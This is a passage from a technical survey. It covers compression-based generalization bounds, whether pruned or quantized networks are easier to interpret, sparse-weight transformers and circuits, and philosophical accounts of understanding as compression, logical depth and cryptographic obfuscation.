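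This can happen even though every network in the set is accurate. For a typical training set, one of the other networks must get nearly all of the training examples wrong. That network is accurate overall, but its few mistakes fall on those examples. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the decision boundaries as simple on a large scale, with "microscopic complexities" that depend on the training data.

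*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) lists the compression bounds of Arora, Zhou, and Dziugaite and Roy among those that use uniform convergence. The Occam bound also holds for every network in the code at once, although its margin depends on each network's description length. It limits the generalization gap in only one direction, but limiting it in both takes just one more bit.

So in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, no code fixed in advance can give short exact descriptions to all the networks that training produces. If one did, the gap would be small in both directions for all of them, which contradicts the theorem. Compression might still remove the microscopic complexities and leave a simpler network with a good bound, but that bound would still have to be extended to the original network. Nagarajan and Kolter report that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in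 their examples. But they don't prove that real image classifiers behave like these examples, and they note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves that for overparameterized models, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Roughly, the same training set and network could arise in two situations, one where the network's answers on unseen inputs are right and one where they are wrong. A valid bound has to allow for the second, which makes it loose in the first. Letting the bound also depend on the learning algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the algorithm does well on certain distributions,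 no bound can be tight for it on all of them.

Once the code is fixed, a compression bound depends only on the training error, the number of examples and the network's description length, so this theorem applies to it. The bound could still be tight for the data people have, provided the code suits that data. But then part of the explanation is that networks with short descriptions in this code can fit real labels, which is an empirical fact that the proof of the bound can't establish.

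In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) try to explain generalization from the data alone. Their bound uses the Rényi entropy of the data distribution, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads over the possible examples. For N equally likely examples, the entropy is ln N. The bound applies to models of any size, as long as the training algorithm ignores the order of the examples. It also accounts for the harm done by random labels, because they raise the entropy.

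However, the number of training examples has to be on the order of the exponential of the entropy. With 60,000 examples, the entropy of an image and its label together could be at most about 11 nats, or 16 bits. If all possible examples were equally likely, there could be only about 60,000 of them, and handwritten digits vary far more than that. Neural networks correctly classify images that aren't in their training data, and a bound that explains this has to depend on how well the network matches the rule behind the labels.

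### Predicting the gap without proving it

A quantity can also track the generalization gap closely without giving any guarantee. Yang and colleagues take the length of the prequential code and subtract the final network's total loss on the training labels. They call this subtraction estimate the prequential regret.

They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and choice of 15,000 training images. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An existing estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. In a test with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the regret's correlations again exceeded 0.9.

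Part of this success follows from how the regret is defined. The prequential code adds up losses on unseen images, so subtracting the training loss leaves something close to a generalization gap averaged over training. The later blocks are also larger, so networks already trained on more than 40% of the images predict the last half of the labels. The regret therefore predicts generalization largely by measuring it, though it has the advantage of not needing a separate test set.

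The theorem that relates the regret to description length applies only if the trained network gives its training labels at least as much probability as they would have for someone who knew the images, the final weights and how training works. Yang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. But if training is deterministic and stores weights in 32 bits, changing even one label will usually change the weights. Someone who knew the images, the weights and how training works could then work out the labels, so the condition would hold only if the network gave every training label a probability of 1.

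The theorem also uses an unusual description length, based on a code that depends on how often training would produce each set of weights from the given images, and so on how likely each set of labels is. If the images fully determined the labels, deterministic training could produce only one network, and describing it would take zero bits no matter how complicated it was.

Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on test error from the PAC-MDL bound, which Avrim Blum and John Langford proved in 2003. The bound applies to a random split of m + n labeled examples into m for training and n for testing. A description with probability P, together with the unlabeled inputs, predicts a label for every example. The bound allows k test errors only if a random split would put at least k of all the mistakes in the test set with probability at least P × δ. A shorter description has a larger P, so the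 bound allows fewer test errors.

In Yang and colleagues' version, the code for the weights depends on which images are in the training set, so the description must specify the split as well. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from N. There are C(m + n, m) possible splits, so specifying one divides P by that number. This makes the bound vacuous. Take a network that makes a mistakes in training and gets every test example wrong. A random split gives a test set made up entirely of mistakes with probability

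C(a + n, n) / C(m + n, n) ≥ 1 / C(m + n, m).

The threshold is 1 / C(m + n, m) multiplied by further factors below one, so this probability always exceeds it. Yang and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 therefore allows a test error of 100% for any regret and any amount of data. For example, two training and two test examples can be split in six ways. If a network is right on both training examples and wrong on both test examples, the probability of a random split separating them this way is 1/6, while the threshold is at most δ/12. Theorem 5.5, their bound for training with random elements, also includes the bits needed to specify the split and is vacuous for the same reason.

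### Is a shorter description more likely to be right?

In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*, Pedro Domingos (1999) distinguished two principles that people call Occam's razor. One is to prefer the simpler of two models that do equally well on new data, because simplicity is valuable in itself. The other is to prefer the simpler of two models that fit the training data equally well, because it will probably do better on new data. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second.

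Domingos argued that the Occam bound does not prove the second principle, because results of this kind depend on how many models one considers, not on how simple they are. Someone could write down 1,024 enormous networks with random weights before seeing any data and give each a 10-bit codeword. If one of them happened to fit the data, it would have the same guarantee as a simple 10-bit program.

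Tom Sterkenburg defends a more limited preference for simplicity in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. A simpler class of hypotheses comes with a better guarantee that learning will find something close to the best hypothesis in the class. This is a practical reason to choose a simple class, but the best hypothesis in it may still be poor.

The universal prior reduces the dependence on language but doesn't remove it. Switching languages can change a description's length by up to the length of a translator between the two languages, which could easily exceed the 1,727 bits that a 10-point penalty allows with 60,000 examples.

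On new data from the same source, the choice of language often makes little difference. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a general language in which every rule is at most a constant factor longer than in a specialized one. If training picks the shortest rule that fits the data, switching to the general language multiplies the description-length term in the guarantee by at most that factor. But training may pick a different rule under each language, and these rules can behave very differently on data from other sources.

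For example, suppose the task is to recognize strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data contain every string of up to four symbols. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits these data perfectly, and in some languages it may be shorter than the intended rule. It would then have at least as good a guarantee for strings of up to four symbols, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

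The researchers found a similar effect in small transformers that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. One model could read all of its earlier working, while the other solved each subproblem in a separate context. With enough training data, both were almost perfect on new expressions of the same kind. On calculations longer than those in training, the accuracy of the first model fell sharply, while the second stayed accurate over most of the lengths tested. A model that can read all of its earlier working can learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer during training. If such a shortcut has a shorter description than the correct rule, as it can, a preference for short descriptions selects the shortcut.

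## Are pruned and quantized networks easier to interpret?

If the weights that pruning removes only obscured a simpler computation, the pruned network should be easier to understand as well as shorter to describe. Three studies tested this with different measures of interpretability, and none found that pruning a trained network makes it easier to interpret. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) counted the units (single filters or neurons) that respond to concepts people have names for. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) used an automated score for how well example images predict a unit's responses. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) measured the size and overlap of circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that carry out particular behaviors.

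### Single units

Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Using the lottery-ticket method, they repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. They then tested 2,048 units on images with pixel-level labels for colors, textures, objects and scenes. A unit matched a concept if the area where it responded most strongly and the area labeled with that concept overlapped by more than 5% of their combined area.

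The number of units that matched a concept stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. Removing weights that the network didn't need for accuracy made it neither more nor less interpretable by this measure.

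Von Rad and Seuffert pruned GoogLeNet, another image classifier, by removing individual weights, whole filters or input channels. Their interpretability score measures how well a unit's response to an image can be predicted from the image's visual similarity to examples that activate the unit strongly or weakly. The score was almost uncorrelated with the share of weights removed (correlation 0.092). But even networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, could score high. For example, a network that mainly distinguishes colors might have very predictable units and still be useless as a classifier. A high score doesn't mean that anyone can explain the network's decisions.

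### Circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Zhang studied decisions more directly, in two transformers trained on ImageNet, DeiT-III and DeiT-B. In the main experiments, Zhang pruned DeiT-III until 70% or 90% of its weights were zero. Most of these experiments used Wanda, which removes weights whose size multiplied by input activity is small. Pruned networks get extra training to restore their accuracy. That training changes even an unpruned network, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training as a control.

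A class circuit here is a set of nodes that reproduces the network's decision on whether an image belongs to one class when every other node is held at its average value. DeiT-III has 74,160 nodes, most of them single activations. Zhang searched for small circuits for 100 classes, then trimmed them so that circuits from different networks reproduced their own networks' decisions equally well.

| Measure (DeiT-III) | Original | Extra training only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
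|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | – | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| How well single units separate classes (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

Modularity measures how cleanly the units divide into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them, compared with randomly shuffled weights. 70% pruning doubled modularity and 90% pruning nearly quadrupled it, but the circuits grew slightly. In a separate comparison, extra training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and 70% pruning added another 0.58. The circuits of different classes also overlapped at least as much as before pruning.

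A class circuit has about 11,000 nodes to interpret, both before and after pruning. Pruned circuits have fewer weights, about 3 times fewer at 70% pruning and 9 times fewer at 90%, but pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights did not fall.

In the last row of the table, the extra training made units less specific to a class, and pruning to 70% reversed a little of that loss. Comparing only the original and pruned networks, without the control, would wrongly suggest that pruning caused the loss.

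To test whether these were the right circuits, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without retraining, then restored the removed weights inside one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' predicted log-probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, pruning had cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

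The evidence that pruning slightly enlarges circuits is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't shrink them. Holding a random 10% of nodes at their average activations left the original network with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned networks with about half, and the 90%-pruned networks with almost none. Some of the extra nodes may therefore be needed only because the test disrupts pruned networks more. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, one 90%-pruned network no longer had clearly larger circuits, though a 70%-pruned one still did.

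### Training with sparse weights from the start

Networks trained with few nonzero weights give a very different result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. They started with a dense network and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

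They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists wrongly, and so did dense models of similar ability.

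Sparser models predict code less well than denser models with the same total number of weights, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Their results also imply that a more interpretable network can have a longer description under a code that lists the positions and values of its nonzero weights. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, larger networks were both more capable and easier to interpret. But each time the total number of weights doubles, recording the positions takes about one more bit per nonzero weight.

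Sparse training may help when pruning doesn't because it lets each neuron read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many of them. Pruning removes connections after training has already organized the computation without that pressure. Zhang proposes this explanation but notes that nobody has tested it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights. Frankle and Bau's pruned networks could reorganize because they were retrained from near the start, but they still gained no concept-matching units. However, those networks kept far more of their weights than OpenAI's sparsest models.

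The two sets of results also use different counts. Gao and colleagues count connections, and Zhang's pruned circuits also shrank by a similar count. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the sparse-training experiment on simple stories and counted nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. So the benefit of sparse training doesn't come only from counting connections.

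But Drori also found that the search can produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which makes no sense. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

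Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori suspects gives more faithful circuits. When most nodes are gone, a normalization step also amplifies the remaining signals, and the search can exploit this. Zhang limited this effect and found that without the limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than dense ones. Small circuits are therefore good evidence only when they also predict the full model's behavior in new situations, as the circuit for nested lists did.

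Sparse models also allow explanations on a finer scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

A method from model compression may offer some of the benefit without sparse training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained weight matrix W as a product A·B of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit with few inputs and outputs. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits from methods that train a replacement for part of the network. Exact factorizations without zeros did not have this advantage, so rewriting the matrix as a product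 is not enough. Unlike ordinary pruning, this method replaces the network's units as well as removing connections.

### Do explanations of the original network still apply?

Quantization keeps every unit and connection, so there is less reason than with pruning to expect a simpler network. Researchers have mostly studied whether findings about the original network still hold after quantization.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit language models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The share of neurons that never respond noticeably was almost identical. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Similar shares don't show that the same neurons still do the same things, however. The number of neurons with a large influence on the answers rose in some models and fell in others. In the layers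 they examined, it rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether individual features survive quantization. The features came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of the features in the dictionary. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed, rounded the model's weights, and compared each feature's activity on the same text before and after rounding. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation between the two was above 0.9.

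| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

When Gemma was quantized to 7 bits, its perplexity improved, but nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Most features that failed at 6 or 7 bits had become noisier but still had correlations above 0.5. Pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount damaged mostly the same features as quantization did.

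Duan used simple rounding, which harms models more than the best current methods do, so the 4-bit figures probably overstate the damage in practice. Predictions can also change without much change in perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model reached the same answers by different means. A fixed autoencoder shows only whether the old features still fit, and a new one might describe the quantized model just as well.

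In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on pruned language models and matched their features to those of the originals. They report that rare features survive much better than common ones. After the smallest 30% of weights were removed from Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. But two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features, so the high survival rates may depend on both autoencoders starting from the same random weights. The paper's use of a single seed suggests that they did. Rare features receive few updates in training, so they could match because they have hardly changed from those starting weights. In one case, 65% of the rarest features counted as surviving in a model whose perplexity had risen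 from 64 to 34,020.

Quantization can also change explanations of single predictions. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantized five image classifiers and compared maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. At 8 bits, maps from one standard method had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals for DenseNet161 but only 0.23 for EfficientNet-B0, even though its accuracy remained competitive. The tests used two small datasets with two classes each.

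Quantizing a model to 2 bits damages factual recall in a different way than quantizing it to 4 bits. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied facts that Llama-3.1-8B recalled correctly at full precision but got wrong at 4 bits. They copied the original model's activations into the quantized model at the last word of the fact's subject. In the early layers, this substantially restored the correct answer at 4 bits, so the later steps still worked and the signal had only become noisy. At 2 bits, it had almost no effect. The 2-bit model's most active 1% of neurons overlapped with the original's by only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical. An explanation of how the original model recalls facts may still apply to the 4-bit model, but not to the 2-bit one.

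A circuit may contribute less to a network's output even when the output barely changes. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-410M, they took ten attention heads that retrieve the right name and rounded them to 4 bits, deliberately badly. The heads' direct contribution to the score for "Mary" over "John" fell by 1.70, but the score fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the network compensated. Some of those parts normally lower the right name's score, and they lowered it less once the signal from the heads weakened.

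Larger models compensated less. When the researchers switched off enough heads that the score would otherwise have fallen by 0.5, Pythia-410M made up the whole loss, while 0.38 of it remained in the 12-billion-parameter version. So nearly unchanged answers from a small model are weak evidence that the original circuit still produces them.

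## Why can a short description be hard to understand?

Pruned networks have shorter descriptions than the originals, but researchers have not found them easier to interpret. This fits poorly with the attractive idea that understanding something means finding a short description of it.

### Understanding as compression

*On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin, 2002) defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression". On this view, a scientific theory is a program that calculates observations, and it explains them only if it is much shorter than they are. Every list of observations fits some rule, because a rule can repeat the list, but a rule as long as the list explains nothing. Chaitin traces the point to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular. The thesis doesn't depend on the claim, which Domingos disputed, that simpler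 theories are more likely to be true.

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, applies the idea to everything people can understand, including proofs, paintings and other people. In this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorized a long logic proof word for word for an exam. If the student had forgotten a single step, even a trivial one, they would have lost the rest. A logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general strategy of the proof, and can rebuild everything else. Short representations also help with new cases, because they are less likely to include the noise in the old ones.

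Some networks fit this view well. The small transformers trained by DeMoss and colleagues shrank in compressed size when they stopped relying on memorized answers and began to generalize.

Wilkenfeld concedes that not every compression improves understanding. A student could shorten a memorized proof slightly by noticing a run of similar symbols, without understanding it any better. Wilkenfeld's account concerns representations that a person could use to reconstruct the information. Someone who only knows which button starts a program that makes predictions hardly understands the subject, because the program, not the person, reconstructs the information.

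That reply matters for neural networks because a computer decodes their compressed files. A person with such a file is in much the same position as the person with the button. The file may still be useful to a human reader. Its shortness doesn't guarantee this, but some short descriptions are clear. For example, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible.

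### Codewords that don't name parts

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed a language model's behavior with an adapter of only 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + U·Σ·(v1·P1 + … + vu·Pu)·Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and identify the few directions in which W has the largest effect. The matrices P1 to Pu are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v1 to vu, which many weight matrices can share. Zhu and colleagues used the same construction for the small adapters in their guarantees.

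Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. The size of this gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper lists the model's accuracy on the same test before this training as 88.2%, a figure taken from other researchers. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

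The 13 numbers take only 208 bits, but reading them reveals almost nothing. If the seventh number is 0.03, the change includes 0.03 times some random matrix. That number has no particular connection with carrying digits, setting up equations or checking answers. A different random seed would produce different matrices, and training would have to find different numbers to get a similar result. The same is true of the image classifiers that Lotfi and colleagues trained in random subspaces.

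Good compression can even make a description harder to read. Chaitin proves that the shortest program for an output can't itself be compressed much. If a far shorter program could print it, we could run that program and then run what it printed, which would produce the same output from fewer bits. The shortest program therefore has almost no repetition. People rely on repetition when they read, so a program is easier to follow when, for instance, it uses the same descriptive name for a quantity throughout.

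Some philosophers think understanding requires structure as well as brevity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, but the things people try to understand seem more structured and interconnected. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two ideas in a model where the content of understanding is compressible and forms a graph of items and the connections between them. A list of coefficients on random matrices is compact but doesn't show how the parts of a calculation fit together.

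Even when one short code for a change is hard to understand, another description of the same change may be clear. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects among a model's existing capabilities and doesn't teach it new ones. In its experiments, small adapters trained on 100 problems were as accurate on two mathematics tests as models trained by reinforcement learning. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the adapters reproduced every change in behavior. But if the argument is right, "the model now chooses its better methods more often" is a short, understandable account of what training did, though nobody could work it out from the adapter's numbers.

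### Knowledge in the decoder

Like Zhu and colleagues' adapters, this adapter is short because the receiver already has the pretrained model. A one-line program that calls a library's sorting function is short for the same reason. Someone who doesn't know how the function works learns very little about sorting from that line.

Morris and colleagues' results suggest that the message can be shorter when the receiver already has more. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance. On the word problems, Qwen models needed fewer than Llama models at every scale, and the researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. The message's length also depends on the kind of new information. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of by reinforcement learning, accuracy reached only 83%. They suspect that a model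 trained on worked solutions has to absorb irrelevant details such as the wording. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer carries at most one bit, which concerns only whether the answer is right.

A training recipe is another description that relies on what the receiver already has. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. They and their students understand that code and can inspect every weight and activation of the trained network, but nobody they know can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the operations on them.

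Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by where the information comes from. Most of the information in a trained network comes from its data, and the world is full of facts that don't follow from any simple rule. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that contains many such facts can't be very compact, and they believe that, so far at least, people need a compact description for any meaningful understanding. They conclude that what people can understand is the architecture, the loss function, the learning rule and the optimization method. These fit into a few equations, and knowing them lets researchers predict the effects of changes and build better systems. Similarly, they recommend that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn instead of trying to describe everything a brain has learned.

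Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have proved that trained networks are beyond understanding. Someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing these networks. Under the demanding test they propose, a programmer should be able to use that language to write a powerful network directly, without training. Researchers have since explained some circuits, such as the one for closing strings, but each explanation covers a single behavior and is far from passing this test.

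A supporter of Chaitin could accept all of this and still argue that the network is hard to understand because its full description is long. A receiver can rebuild the network from the recipe only if they have the training data, and including that data makes the description enormous.

This defense fails for AlphaZero, an example that Finzi and colleagues discuss. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing only against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so the complete description of the trained network is short, and no dataset is missing from it. Yet the network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the values of pieces, none of which is apparent from the rules and the algorithm. To produce the network from the short description, the decoder has to run thousands of hours of computation on specialized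 processors.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

Lillicrap and Kording use the game of Go as their example of something with no known compact description, by which they mean a compact way to evaluate a position instantly. In one sense, perfect play does have a very compact description, which is a short program that follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. But the program would never finish, because there are more than 10^(10^48) possible games.

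In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this difference called logical depth, which he summarized in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is deep if producing it from a nearly minimal description takes a lot of computation. More exactly, it is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Those s bits are like unsupported assumptions in the fast program. If s is 20, a fast program for the object is about a million times less likely to be generated by coin tosses than a shorter, slower one.

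A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is essentially a copy of the string, which is fast to print. A table of the best moves in a complicated game is probably deep. A short program can compute the table from the rules of the game with a search procedure, but this takes a very long time. A program that contains the whole table can print it quickly, but is far longer.

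Bennett's example is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. If exactly two of a cell's four nearest neighbors (two on each side) are black, the cell's next color is the opposite of the color it had one step before the current one. Otherwise, its next color is the same as that earlier color. Starting from a repeating pattern with one defect, this rule produces a growing and increasingly intricate trail. The depth of the row increases at first, because the pattern contains evidence of a longer and longer history. After an extremely long time, the evidence has degraded so much that the row looks random, and it becomes shallow again.

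The short program that produces a deep object need not be deep itself. Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it makes a computer start a long computation that eventually ends. Such an input determines the result but contains no evidence that anyone has run the computation, and it can look completely random. Codes that replay a network's training are similar. Someone with a requential file must still decode it to get the network, which takes about as long as training.

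The cellular automata in Finzi and colleagues' experiments have equally short rules, yet their results are not equally easy to predict. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors, so eight bits specify each rule. The transformers had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random start:

| Rule | Next value of a cell | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
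| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | The network soon predicted the row as well as possible |
| 30 | Left XOR (center OR right) | The network made no progress |
| 54 | (Left OR right) XOR center | The network kept improving slowly |

Under rule 15, each step moves every value one place to the right and flips it between 0 and 1. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the final row is the original row moved 48 places to the right, and it can be found without working through the intermediate steps. Under rule 30, a single 1 surrounded by zeros grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. Each step is easy to check, but the transformers found no shortcut to the 48th step.

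A person with limited time may be better off with a longer description. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with a very simple rule. An observer with unlimited computation needs only the rule to predict everything, but one who can't run every step predicts better by also learning which objects tend to form, how they move and what happens when they meet. These facts all follow from the rule, so they add nothing to the shortest description, but they are much of what an expert on the game knows.

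Chaitin deliberately leaves out running time because including it would spoil the mathematical theory. He counts finding a few simple laws as understanding, even if their consequences take very long to calculate. This is a reasonable way to use "understanding" in physics, but with a neural network, people usually want to know the consequences, such as what the network will do with an unusual input and why.

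A deep, slow program can still have properties that are easy to know. For example, we can prove that the exhaustive Go program plays perfectly even if we don't know any move it would make. Researchers who study a trained network normally have its weights, so someone has already done the long computation. The network is still hard for them to understand because the weights contain the results of training but not the reasons for those results.

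### Programs that hide their properties

Cryptography provides the most extreme cases. Without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish the output of a secure pseudorandom generator from coin tosses. A pseudorandom function gives a random-looking answer to any input, and only someone with its secret key can predict the answers. Cryptographers believe both exist, though nobody has proved it. JAX, a software library for training neural networks, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The output has a short description, but nobody can practically find it from the output alone. Bennett calls such objects "cryptic".

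Having the whole program doesn't always help. Let G be a secure pseudorandom generator that turns a 128-bit seed into 256 bits, and consider a program that contains a fixed 256-bit string y:

- If G(x) = y, output 1.
- Otherwise, output 0.

Suppose the programmer chose y by tossing coins. G has at most 2^128 outputs, and there are 2^256 possible strings, so almost certainly no input gives y and the program always outputs 0. Suppose instead that the programmer picked a secret seed s and set y = G(s). The program then outputs 1 for the input s. Telling these two programs apart requires telling an output of G from a random string, which is infeasible by assumption. So even with the full text of this short program, nobody can work out whether it ever outputs 1. Small networks can compute basic logical operations such as XOR, so a larger network built from them can carry out the same program.

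The mechanism of this program is still easy to understand, because only the answer to one question about it is hidden. Program obfuscators try to hide the mechanism too. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but, ideally, studying the new code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this ideal for every program. A weaker kind guarantees that if two programs of equal length compute the same function, no feasible analysis of an obfuscated version can determine which of them it came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

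So if one of the two programs has a clear structure and the other a tangled one, a reader of the obfuscated code can't tell which was the original. This is only partly an argument against understanding as compression, because obfuscated code is usually much longer than the original. Its short description consists of the original program, the obfuscator and a random seed. Anyone who has that description can read the original program, but the description is hard to find from the obfuscated code.

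These are worst cases, designed to resist analysis. Ordinary training can't produce a network that predicts a secure pseudorandom function from examples, because the network would provide a feasible way to distinguish the function from a random one, which its security rules out. A network trained on photographs or text is therefore unlikely to acquire a cryptographic function by accident, although someone could deliberately build one into its weights. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no practical method can reveal every property of every short program. But these worst cases don't establish how hard it is to understand the networks people actually train, and the explained circuits in sparse transformers show that at least some computations in such networks can be found.

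## How is the length of an explanation measured, and how does it differ from the length of the weights?

The circuit for closing strings in OpenAI's sparse language model has 12 nodes and 9 connections. This count roughly measures the explanation's length, but a better measure must also account for what each node does and how much of the model's behavior the explanation misses.

### The length of a proof

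One way to measure an explanation's length is to turn the explanation into a proof and measure the proof's length. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and 8,320 weights, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The goal was to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

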